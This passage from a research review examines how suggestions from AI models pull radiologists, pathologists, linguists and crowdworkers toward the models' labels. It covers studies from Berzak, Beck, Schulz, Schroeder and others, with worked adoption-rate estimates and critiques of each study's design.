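Chung and colleagues suspect that the model traced these organs "too accurately", following their edges more closely than the training oncologist had. Participants may have found the model's outlines acceptable and left them unchanged. In a separate blind comparison, reviewers had preferred human outlines of the liver and right kidney more than 70% of the time. If the explanation is right, the suggestions pulled people toward a pattern in the model's outlines that was absent from its training labels.

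This evidence is weak, however. All ten participants outlined the same scan, so a small quirk in the model's outline of one patient's kidneys could explain the whole fall. The researchers had too few data for significance tests, and all the participants worked unaided first.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The wrong suggestions in these studies mostly came from real models, which tend to fail on difficult cases. Experimenters can separate the effect of a wrong suggestion from the difficulty of the case by choosing which suggestions will be wrong. RSNA describes a 2023 study in which radiologists assigned mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with advice from a "purported AI". Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time when the advice was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong.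 For radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%.

Experience therefore gave only partial protection. These effects are larger than in the laryngeal study, where pathologists overruled the model in 29 of the 48 readings in which it had missed a cancer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing among several neighbouring categories leaves more room for doubt than deciding whether a slide shows cancer.

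Explanations can also strengthen the pull. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study in which physicians received AI advice with either local explanations, which concern the particular image, or global explanations, which concern the system more generally. With local explanations, their accuracy was 92.8% when the advice was correct and 23.6% when it was wrong, compared with 85.3% and 26.1% with global explanations. Physicians given local explanations tended to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right.

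AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to flag a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Some may therefore have missed the cancer because they never examined it properly, not because they weighed the AI's opinion against their own. A warning that the model can be wrong might do little to prevent such errors.

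Deliberate errors are good for measuring over-reliance, but they can't show a pull toward training labels, because the experimenters choose the wrong answers. A model that has learned a convention makes systematic, often plausible errors. Annotators could find these harder to spot than deliberate errors, or they might recognise the pattern after enough examples.

### What rising agreement can and can't show

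Agreement between annotators rose in every grading study here that measured it, usually by more than their match with the reference did. Seeing the same suggestions can be enough to produce such a rise. The table shows how often annotators would have to adopt suggestions, independently of one another, to explain the whole rise. The calculation is the same as for the Penn Treebank.

| Task | Agreement, unaided → aided | Adoption rate that would explain the rise | Change against the reference |
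|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate biopsies, developers' standard | 0.74 → 0.86 | 0.68 | Kappa up 0.07 |
| Knee films, separate specialists | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.59 | Three of six junior readers improved |
| Laryngeal biopsies | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.56 | Accuracy up about 5 points |
| Knee films, Osteoarthritis Initiative | 0.39 → 0.78 | 0.80 | Accuracy up 6 points |
| Side effects, first set of notes | 0.22 → 0.85 | 0.90 | Severity accuracy up 4 points over both sets, not significant |
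| Side effects, second set of notes | 0.51 → 0.82 | 0.80 | As above |

The studies measured agreement differently, so the rates are approximate and the rows shouldn't be ranked. The rates are mainly useful for checking whether copying is a plausible explanation.

Before their main experiment on side-effect notes, Gallifant and colleagues had two research coordinators use the system for three months. The coordinators' severity grades agreed with the model's at an average kappa of 0.89 but with each other's at only 0.80, which suggests that the model was the main thing their labels had in common. In the main experiment, aided staff agreed closely on severity but got about one label in six wrong, so they must have made many of the same errors. The researchers attribute the rise in agreement to anchoring and write that they couldn't distinguish better consistency from complacency.

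Independent copying is a poorer explanation for the laryngeal biopsies, because the aided pathologists still disagreed with the model on 32% of slides. If their unaided diagnoses would have matched the model's on half the slides, their adoption rate was 0.36. Independent copying at that rate would account for less than half of the rise in agreement among the pathologists. The rest could come from pathologists accepting suggestions on the same slides. The displayed confidence may have encouraged this, since their match with the reference improved from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence predictions and hardly changed on the others. The suggestions may also have helped several pathologists find the right answer. Both probably happened, since accuracy rose too.

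Higher agreement means that a patient's result depends less on which doctor reads the image. This helps, for example, when a trial needs similar patients at every hospital. But agreement rose about as much for the prostate outlines, where the aided borders matched the consensus worse, as for the prostate biopsies, where the aided grades matched outside experts better.

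## Text annotation experiments with suggestions from known models

Researchers who study text annotation usually train the suggesting model themselves, so they know whose labels it learned from, unlike users of many commercial medical tools. Most of these models are years old and make far more errors than current ones, so their accuracy scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experimental designs are still useful because even a much better model learns somebody's labelling conventions.

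### Three corrected versions of the same sentences

Berzak and colleagues studied part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on (its head) and names the relation between them. For example, in "she reads books", "she" depends on "reads" as its subject, and "books" depends on "reads" as its object.

The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The annotators were five MIT students with a background in linguistics, two months of training and another five months of joint work on such essays. For each sentence, four of the students were randomly assigned different jobs. One labelled the sentence by hand, a second corrected those labels, a third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. This produced three reference sets of labels for the same sentences. Where the sets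 differed, the fifth student ranked the competing labels without knowing their source.

The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser found both the right head and the right relation, according to each set.

| Reference set | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human labels | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored about equally well against the corrected human labels. Each scored higher, by 2.5 points on average, against the labels students made by correcting the other parser's output, although those students had not seen suggestions for those sentences from the parser being tested. This gain reflects a pull toward something the two parsers share. Each parser gained a further 3.9 points against the corrected version of its own output, and this part of the pull is specific to that parser.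 A developer who tested Turbo only against its own corrected output would report an error rate of 11%, compared with 18% against the human labels.

These gains don't show that the corrected output was worse, because the suggestions may also have prevented some slips by the students. But when a student had approved a label that only one parser proposed and that the human set contradicted, the judges ranked the human label higher in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. Experienced annotators therefore approved errors peculiar to one parser, which made the labels worse. They did so even though they had to delete a symbol beside each word to approve it, a step meant to stop them from accepting labels without looking.

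When both parsers had proposed the approved label, the judge preferred the human label in just 52% to 58% of cases, and only the 58% for heads differed significantly from an even split. These cases were also more common, with 424 disagreements about heads compared with 231 where only one parser had erred.

Some of this contrast may arise because a label that both parsers propose has two sources behind it. But the sources aren't independent, because both parsers learned from the English Web Treebank, an existing collection of labelled sentences. They may have picked up a convention from that treebank that the students wouldn't have followed on their own. They may also share a weakness, such as trouble linking words that are far apart, or they may have been right where the human labels were wrong. Faulty grammar in the essays isn't the main cause, because Berzak and colleagues got the same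 results after correcting it.

The design can't separate these explanations, because a convention in the treebank would affect both parsers. The judges' nearly even verdict is consistent with a harmless difference of convention, but also with a mixture of parser errors and human mistakes.

The judges were also not independent, because they came from the same five students. These students had met every week for months to settle hard cases and had practised on sentences from the English Web Treebank. Their shared habits could have tilted the rankings toward the human labels, and could also have hidden a treebank convention that all five had absorbed.

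Berzak and colleagues propose that annotators correct the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest by hand. This would keep much of the time that suggestions save, since Turbo and RBG agreed on 87% of words, and it would remove errors that only one parser makes. But it would let through any convention that all the parsers had learned from a common source, because they would not disagree about it.

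A separate experiment by the same team shows how closely programs can fit one set of labels. The students labelled 300 Penn Treebank sentences twice, independently and by hand, and other students reviewed each version. The two versions had the same tag on 95.7% of words. Automatic taggers trained on Penn labels had for years matched those labels on more than 97% of words. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the pattern already seen with networks for medical images.

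### Check items that the model had already learned

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, report a much larger benefit from suggestions, but the way they measured it inflates the result. Four researchers labelled 200 German tweets by whether they supported, rejected or merely commented on government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. The researchers agreed only moderately at first (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54), then settled the final labels together. These labels were used to train a German version of BERT, an early language model.

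The researchers then asked 21 social science students to label other tweets. The students had written guidelines but no training. Seven worked without suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from the fixed model. The last seven saw the fixed model's suggestions in the first round, then suggestions from a model the researchers kept retraining on each student's own labels.

To check quality, the researchers mixed 60 expert-labelled tweets into each student's work. Students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of these tweets, while students who received the fixed model's suggestions matched on 91%. Agreement among students was also higher with the suggestions, at a kappa of 0.78 compared with 0.48 without them.

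The 60 check tweets were among the 200 tweets that the researchers had used to build the model. The suggestions students saw on the check tweets matched the expert labels 97% of the time, whereas the model's accuracy was 68% on tweets held back from training.

If students had taken the suggestion 77% of the time, whether or not it was right, the adoption formula gives a gain of 0.77 × (97 − 71), or 20 points, which is the whole improvement. At the same rate on new tweets, where the model was right about 68% of the time, their accuracy would have fallen by about two points. The new tweets make up most of the published dataset and have no expert labels to check against.

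There is good evidence that the students didn't follow the model so blindly on new tweets. Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't grow more trusting. A student who adopted 77% of suggestions regardless of quality would have accepted close to 90%, even if her own label matched the model's only half the time. The students' scores on the check tweets imply that they accepted at least 88% of the suggestions there, so they apparently rejected more suggestions where the model was more often wrong.

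The students' corrections also look sensible. In 99 cases they changed "comment" to "unrelated", often because the model had reacted to a word such as "measures" in a tweet unrelated to government policy. One of these tweets was about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip. They also changed 101 "support" labels to "comment" or "unrelated", and found an opinion in 88 tweets that the model had labelled neutral.

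The aided students saw the suggestions from the start, so we don't know what they would have answered alone. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes in several languages, avoids this problem by collecting an unaided label first, citing work by Schroeder and colleagues on anchoring.

Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels, leaving out the check tweets, and tested them on the experts' 200 tweets. Models trained on the aided groups' labels did better than those trained on the unaided group's. This is stronger evidence than the results on the check tweets, because the students' labels for other tweets had to reflect how the experts labelled in general. However, the experts' labels were also the suggesting model's training labels, so the better scores could partly come from the experts' habits, passed on through the suggestions.

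Retraining the model on a student's own labels could create a loop in which the student accepts an error and the model then suggests it more often. The experiment showed no general sign of this. Students whose model was retrained accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second, and their accuracy on the check tweets fell from 84% to 82%. Individual students differed, and one accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted. The test was short, with at most 70 new labels per student.

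The retrained group also gives an idea of how much small groups differ for other reasons. In the first round, both groups saw suggestions from the same expert-trained model, but the retrained group scored 84% and the fixed group scored 90%. The retrained group had only six members by then, because the researchers had removed a student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. Removing the student was a reasonable way to protect the dataset, but it excluded the clearest case of the over-reliance that the study was examining.

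### Experts, a control group and personal models

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) tested experts on a harder task. University students of medicine and teaching had written short texts explaining how they diagnosed a fictional patient's disease or a fictional pupil's behavioural problems. Nine experts marked the passages where a student gathered evidence, evaluated it, proposed a hypothesis or drew a conclusion. A passage could begin and end anywhere, and unaided experts agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.65).

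Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts received suggestions. The other four experts, the control group, did not. The table gives the agreement between each group's labels and the model's output for the same texts, measured as Krippendorff's alpha. The control group's agreement shows how often experts reach the model's answer on their own.

| Phase | Medicine: aided group | Medicine: control | Teaching: aided group | Teaching: control |
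|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| First phase with suggestions | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Second phase | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Third phase | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The two groups matched the model about equally before the suggestions began. Afterwards, the aided experts matched it 0.07 to 0.14 more closely than the control group did. Schulz and colleagues accept that this indicates a bias but call it negligible. They point out that an aided and an unaided expert agreed with each other about as well as two unaided experts did, and that both groups used the four categories in nearly the same proportions.

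The agreement between aided and unaided experts does provide some evidence that the aided experts accepted mostly suggestions their colleagues would have agreed with. In the first phase with suggestions, the teaching figures imply an adoption rate of about 0.17. If the aided experts had adopted suggestions at that rate regardless of quality, their agreement with the control group would have been about 0.68. It was 0.73, the same as the agreement between the two control annotators.

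But the comparison relies on only two control annotators per subject. In one later phase, the medical pair agreed much less than expected by chance (an alpha of −0.47), because one of them had labelled the evaluation of evidence very differently. The category proportions are even weaker evidence, since an annotator can copy many labels without changing the totals.

The source of the training labels matters most here. The model was trained on consensus labels that the same nine experts had produced without suggestions in earlier phases, so its suggestions could reinforce the experts' own conventions but could hardly introduce anyone else's. A finding of little harm is therefore reassuring for a team that trains a model on its own labels, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained on another team's labels.

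In a further phase, the researchers gave each aided expert a personal model, trained on 250 texts with that expert's own labels. Four of the five models matched their expert's labels better than they matched the group's consensus labels, by 0.01 to 0.06 in F1, so they had learned some individual habits. Agreement among the aided teaching experts was 0.72 with personal models, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 with a shared model. Schulz and colleagues attributed this to each expert moving toward a different model.

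Their figures only weakly support that explanation. The aided experts agreed with their personal models more than the control group did, by 0.12 in medicine and 0.08 in teaching. But they also agreed more with the shared model, whose suggestions they weren't seeing in that phase, by 0.13 and 0.08. The personal and shared models were trained on some of the same texts and probably made many of the same suggestions. A clearer test would have given some experts a colleague's model, because an expert who follows her own model moves toward habits she already has.

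### Why some studies report no bias

Later papers disagree about what Fort and Sagot (2010) found in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*. Schulz and colleagues cite it as evidence that suggestions bias annotators, while Beck, Lee and colleagues cite it as finding an influence but no clear bias. The data partly support both readings.

Two annotators tagged 50 Penn Treebank sentences by hand. Later they tagged the same sentences with suggestions, half from a good tagger (96.4% accurate) and half from a poor one (81.6%). The taggers had learned from other parts of the Penn Treebank, and Penn labels were also the reference, so the scores measure agreement with the standard the taggers were trained on.

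| Annotator and tagger | By hand | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator, good tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate annotator, poor tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate annotator, good tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate annotator, poor tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Each row covers only about 500 words, so one percentage point is about five words. The less accurate annotator improved with both taggers, perhaps partly through practice. The more accurate annotator got worse with the poor tagger, making mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot attribute them to lapses in concentration.

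With the good tagger, this annotator's accuracy hardly changed, but the kind of error did. Working by hand, the annotator had made mostly random slips. With suggestions, about four of the nine remaining errors repeated the tagger's recurring mistake of labelling past participles as adjectives. The Penn labels counted these words as participles, so the annotator had moved toward a model error and away from the training labels.

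Fort and Sagot add that this annotator's hand-made labels were better than the Penn reference. Some of the "errors" in the by-hand column were therefore probably corrections, and the annotator's score could have risen because they adopted Penn's mistakes.

Rosset, Grouin and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Automatic Named Entity Pre-Annotation for Out-of-Domain Human Annotation* that suggestions caused no detectable bias. Four experienced and four new annotators marked people, places, organisations and similar items in French parliamentary debates and newspaper articles. The model had learned from broadcast news and missed about a third of the items. Annotators missed fewer items with full suggestions (16.5%) than without suggestions (18.9%), whereas relying on the model should have made them miss more. They also made fewer false and misclassified marks. F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for the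 experienced annotators and from 0.68 to 0.74 for the new ones.

The reference standard weakens this result. Rosset and colleagues built it by majority vote among all eight annotators' versions of each text, and only two of the eight were made without suggestions. This is a mild form of incorporation bias. If several annotators missed an item because the model didn't suggest it, the reference could omit it too, and the omission would not count as an error.

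The risk also depends on the task. A tagger labels every word, so an annotator always has something to check. When marking names, an annotator also has to notice what the model left out. Fort and Sagot cite an earlier study in which annotators missed names that the model hadn't marked. Rosset and colleagues suggest that their model missed so many items that its gaps were obvious. If a model missed only one name in fifty, annotators could well find its omissions harder to notice.

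Beck, Lee and colleagues also list a 2014 experiment by Lingren and colleagues among those that found no measurable bias in experts. Annotators marked medical terms in clinical trial announcements, which probably leaves less room for competing conventions than deciding whether a tweet expresses an opinion or a sentence evaluates evidence.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, studied Czech annotation with a better design and a much stronger parser. Two annotators corrected the parser's output for each text while two others labelled the same text from scratch, and the pairs regularly swapped roles. When they had no other aids, the annotators got every detail right on 94.5% of words with suggestions and 94.3% without, a difference well within chance.

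The parser alone scored about 91% on similar text. If the four annotators had accepted half of its suggestions regardless of quality, their score would have fallen to about 92.6%, so they evidently caught many of its errors. However, the parser was trained on data from the treebank project whose rules the annotators were applying. The experiment is good evidence that people can correct a strong parser within one project, but it could hardly detect a pull toward conventions that the annotators and the parser already shared.

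Annotators check some models' suggestions more carefully than others'. Both of Fort and Sagot's annotators felt that they concentrated less when they had suggestions. *Pre-annotation Matters* (2025), a study of tagging and parsing in an Alsatian dialect, reports that annotators adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. This is efficient, but it means that a good model's rare errors get less scrutiny than a poor model's frequent ones.

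Differences in expertise explain part of the disagreement between studies. In a rough comparison using the adoption formula, Berzak and colleagues' figures imply an adoption rate of 0.39 for Turbo and 0.32 for RBG. For the experts in the diagnosis study, the rate was between 0.13 and 0.31 while they shared a model. For the untrained students, it was perhaps 0.45 on new tweets, if their own labels would have matched the model's half the time. Experts resisted suggestions more than untrained students did, but suggestions still influenced the MIT students substantially despite their months of training.

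Berzak and colleagues report a clear anchoring effect that lowered quality, while Schulz and colleagues report a negligible bias. These conclusions differ more than the rates do, since the highest rate in Schulz's diagnosis study is close to the lowest in Berzak's parsing study. Much of the difference comes from the tests they used. Berzak and colleagues had judges examine only the words on which the versions differed, where harm is easiest to see. Schulz and colleagues tested whether aided experts still agreed with their colleagues, and a moderate pull toward the group's own conventions would hardly change that agreement. An overall accuracy score is even less sensitive, because helpful and harmful changes can cancel out.

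## Suggestions from large language models in labelling by judgement

A general language model hasn't learned the task from one team's labels, so researchers usually have no training labels to compare annotators' answers with. Annotators who follow the model's suggestions move toward how the model applies a category, such as how much a speaker must say about statistics before a decision counts as "based on data". Several of these studies also compare aided annotators with an unaided crowd instead of with experts.

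A model's suggestions depend partly on who writes its instructions. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) showed annotators ChatGPT's explanations of why an Instagram post might be advertising. The model had tended not to label posts as sponsored, so the researchers told it to favour that label when in doubt. Annotators who saw the explanations agreed with one another more often. But the researchers checked accuracy only on posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad". These all counted as sponsored, so a push toward that label could raise the accuracy score but not lower it.

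### How far a crowd moved

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how much crowdworkers' labels moved toward a model's. The crowdworkers labelled 200 quotes from community conversations about vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes, and 200 from conversations about local problems in Boston, choosing from 41. For the New York quotes, one group worked unaided, one saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, one saw them as a list credited to AI, and one saw them already highlighted in the form. A fifth group saw labels from Llama 3.1, an open model. For the Boston quotes, one group worked unaided and one saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list. Five people in each group labelled each quote, and nobody took part in more than one group.

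The published abstract of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports 350 annotators, which is the number the design needs with seven groups and 20 quotes per person. The preprint reports 410. It also mentions that some tasks passed from one annotator to another, which may explain part of the difference.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels on the New York quotes that the crowd also chose.

| Votes needed | Unaided crowd | Crowds shown GPT-4's labels |
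|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting probably made the movement look larger than it was for each person, because voting cancels independent mistakes but amplifies a pull that all the annotators share. If every annotator independently chooses a given GPT-4 label 45% of the time, a majority of five will choose it 41% of the time. If suggestions raise the individual rate to 70%, the majority rate rises to 84%.

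The plain list didn't mention AI, but the labels of annotators who saw it still moved a long way toward GPT-4's. Trust in machines is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although some annotators may have guessed where the suggestions came from. The suggestions also saved no time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, but the aided groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

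GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the researchers scored its labels against the majority labels of unaided annotators. It was 0.79 when they scored the same labels against those of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list. The rise was largest for "health education and support", from 0.20 to 0.76. F1 stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic, where the unaided annotators had already largely agreed with the model. The parsers in Berzak and colleagues' experiment also scored higher against annotations that people had made by correcting the parsers' own output.

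The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest of three personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19 such quotes, which tied this motive for second place.

### Whether moving toward the model was an improvement

The 15 extra quotes may be ones that crowdworkers had overlooked while checking a long list of themes. A language model caught this kind of omission in *WhoSaidIt*, where it picked up the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker after human annotators had missed it. GPT-4 may instead apply "based on data" more loosely than the people who defined the theme. Schroeder and colleagues compared the aided labels only with the model's and the unaided crowd's, so their results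 don't show which explanation is right. The community workers who wrote the New York themes had also labelled quotes from the conversations, and scoring both crowds against those labels would have come closer to testing label quality.

Labels from unaided crowdworkers are a poor substitute for expert labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares agreement among experts, trained non-expert coders, crowdworkers and language models. On texts that several language models labelled alike, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, while crowdworkers agreed much less. A crowdworker who follows a model on such a text probably moves toward the experts as well. On texts the models labelled differently, agreement among experts fell to 60%, so even an expert panel might not be able to tell whether following a model improved a label. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026)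 does not assume that human consensus is correct, and instead has experts check human and language-model labels blind.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of judges trained by NIST, the American standards institute. The judges decided whether a passage cited in an AI-written answer supported the sentence citing it fully, partly or not at all. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of sentences when they worked unaided and on 72% when they could see its label. The two conditions covered different search topics, which may explain some of the rise. An outside judge then labelled from scratch 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge had disagreed.

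| Condition of the NIST judge | Outside judge matched GPT-4o | Outside judge matched the NIST judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 51% | 31% |
| Had seen GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% |

Unaided judges disagreed with GPT-4o on 44% of sentences. GPT-4o's 20-point lead over the NIST judges in matching the outside judge on those sentences means it would match that judge about 9 points more often overall. With suggestions, agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72%, which implies that judges adopted its label in about 36% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. At that rate, the suggestions would have raised the NIST judges' agreement with the outside judge by about 3 points, so moving toward the model probably improved their labels slightly by that judge's standard.

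In the second row, the NIST judges had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, but the outside judge agreed with GPT-4o more often. The NIST judges don't seem to have been good at choosing which suggestions to reject.

But this depends on one person's judgement, and the disputes seem to come partly from different labelling conventions. Of the disputed sentences, the NIST judges labelled 47% "no support", GPT-4o labelled about half "partial support", and the outside judge labelled half "full support". A stricter outside judge could have reversed the result. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o even more than the outside judge did, but this is weak evidence because the two language models may share the same errors.

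### Wrong suggestions with a known right answer

Beck and colleagues chose a task with clear rules and answers that experts had already established, which avoided the question of whose reading should count. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Everyone checked ten tables, but only the last seven counted toward the results, and four of those came with a wrong suggestion.

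The study calls accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection. Annotators handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions. This last kind of error most resembles an unfamiliar labelling convention, because the figure looks right to anyone who doesn't know the rule well. However, each of these percentages comes from very few tables. Difficult rules also caused overcorrection. On one table, checking the suggestion required knowing how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of annotators accepted it even though it was right.

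Like over-reliance in the knee study, undercorrection includes errors that annotators might have made without the suggestions.

The experiment randomly varied three things. Offering a bonus to the most accurate annotators had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. Annotators who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more of the wrong suggestions, which the abstract presents as a harm, but also more of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for annotators' characteristics.

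Attitudes to AI mattered more. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more of the right ones, and were more accurate overall.

The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic accepts 25% of wrong suggestions and rejects 25% of right ones, while a trusting annotator accepts 35% of wrong suggestions and rejects 15% of right ones. If four out of seven suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the trusting annotator 74%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is still right 75% of the time, but the trusting annotator is right 83% of the time. A project with a good model could therefore get worse labels by choosing sceptical annotators.

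### A consensus that includes the scored label

Ambiguous items have no established answer, so researchers sometimes compare annotators with the consensus of their own group. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, by Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, did this with surveillance-style video. Eighteen volunteers each marked when events began and ended in ten clips, named the events and flagged them as normal or abnormal. Five of each person's clips came with suggestions from a system built on CLIP, a model that links images to text. CLIP isn't a large language model, but the task also involves items that people can interpret in different ways.

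The researchers measured agreement on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement with the consensus of each clip's six annotators was 0.64 for annotations made with suggestions and 0.63 for those made without. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without. In the abstract of *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* on the conference website, the researchers use the first comparison to support the conclusion that there was no large shift away from human consensus. In the revised paper, they warn against treating that comparison as independent evidence, since every annotation helped to form the consensus it was compared with.

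Because of this overlap, if six people choose between two labels by tossing coins, each will match the majority 66% of the time instead of 50%, with ties broken at random. The model also influenced the consensus, because on average three of each clip's six annotators had seen the suggestions. If those three always copied the model and the other three tossed coins, the copiers would match the consensus 94% of the time and the others 56%, so copying the model would look like good judgement. A fairer reference would use only unaided annotators and leave out the person being scored.

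According to the editing records, annotators left 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled 50%. They deleted none, so they may have kept the model's basic division of the clip while correcting its details. The spread in marked end times fell by 42% while the variety of event names hardly changed, so the suggestions seem mostly to have standardised when events began and ended. But the researchers measured agreement in 25-second blocks, so boundary changes of a second or two can't explain much of the rise in agreement. In 25 of the 30 clips, segments marked with suggestions fitted CLIP's grouping of the images better than those marked without them, which is more direct evidence of a pull toward the model.

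### Analysts, experts and warnings

Specialists also shift their labels toward what language models suggest. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six analysts assigned 13 topics to passages from school improvement plans under three conditions: without a language model's suggestions, with them, and with them plus an explicit warning about anchoring.

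| | Unaided | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning barely reduced analysts' agreement with the model. Analysts also worked fastest on the passages with the warning, which gives little reason to think it made them check more carefully. However, they did those passages last, so practice may explain the extra speed.

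Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts assigned any of the topics, and they conclude that analysts didn't rely too heavily on the model. But stable totals are weak evidence for that conclusion, as they were in the diagnosis study, and the estimates were imprecise enough to miss a change of 10 percentage points in the most common topics.

The analysts had earlier drawn up lists of topics in pairs. The unaided pair listed 15 topics, the pair given suggestions listed eight, and the pair given suggestions with a warning listed 11. Seven of the warned pair's topics overlapped with the model's list of eight, compared with three for the pair that had suggestions but no warning. One pair per condition is too few to show that the warning backfired, but it clearly didn't make the warned pair's list independent of the model's. All six analysts then discussed the lists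 and agreed on 13 final topics. Five of these, including attendance and classroom environment, weren't on the model's list. Discussion with unaided colleagues may have preserved distinctions that the model had missed.

High acceptance rates don't always mean that suggestions pull annotators strongly. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested suggestions with experts who record details of attacks for the Global Terrorism Database. The experts used about 60% of the suggestions and worked 25% faster. But experts who hadn't seen the suggestions gave matching answers more than 55% of the time. If the two figures are comparable, the suggestions changed only about one answer in 20, an adoption rate of roughly 0.11 among answers that would otherwise have differed. The comparison is rough because some of the study's measures count differently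 worded answers as matches.

Experts also accepted suggestions more often when the database clearly defined the detail in question. They used the model's answer for the country 92% of the time but for the location only 40% of the time, since "location" could mean anything from a region to a particular building. Gu and colleagues add that the models didn't have the database's codebook, which experts use to separate overlapping categories. The models also tended to invent details. When the news reports lacked a detail, most of the models identified it as missing only about a quarter of the time.

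### People who rate AI answers

AI developers use human ratings to train and test their models, and raters increasingly have AI help. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used AI to mark likely errors before people scored the translations. This cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds, and they report little automation bias.

Newer experiments examine what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong.

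Two competing answers may anchor people less than one, and the second answer may sometimes have been correct when the first was wrong. But the questions were also so hard that people's accuracy had little room to fall. The experiment had no group that saw only one answer, so it can't show how much the second answer helped.

Suggestions can also bring a net gain even when people accept some bad ones. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers caught most of the incorrect recommendations but accepted some, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement, so the adoption formula would also predict a gain.

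Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the opposite case, where people were better than the model. At Google DeepMind, they had crowdworkers judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and scored these judgements against labels from high-quality human raters. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of them, and unaided crowdworkers were right on 69%. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output and were warned repeatedly that it could mislead them.

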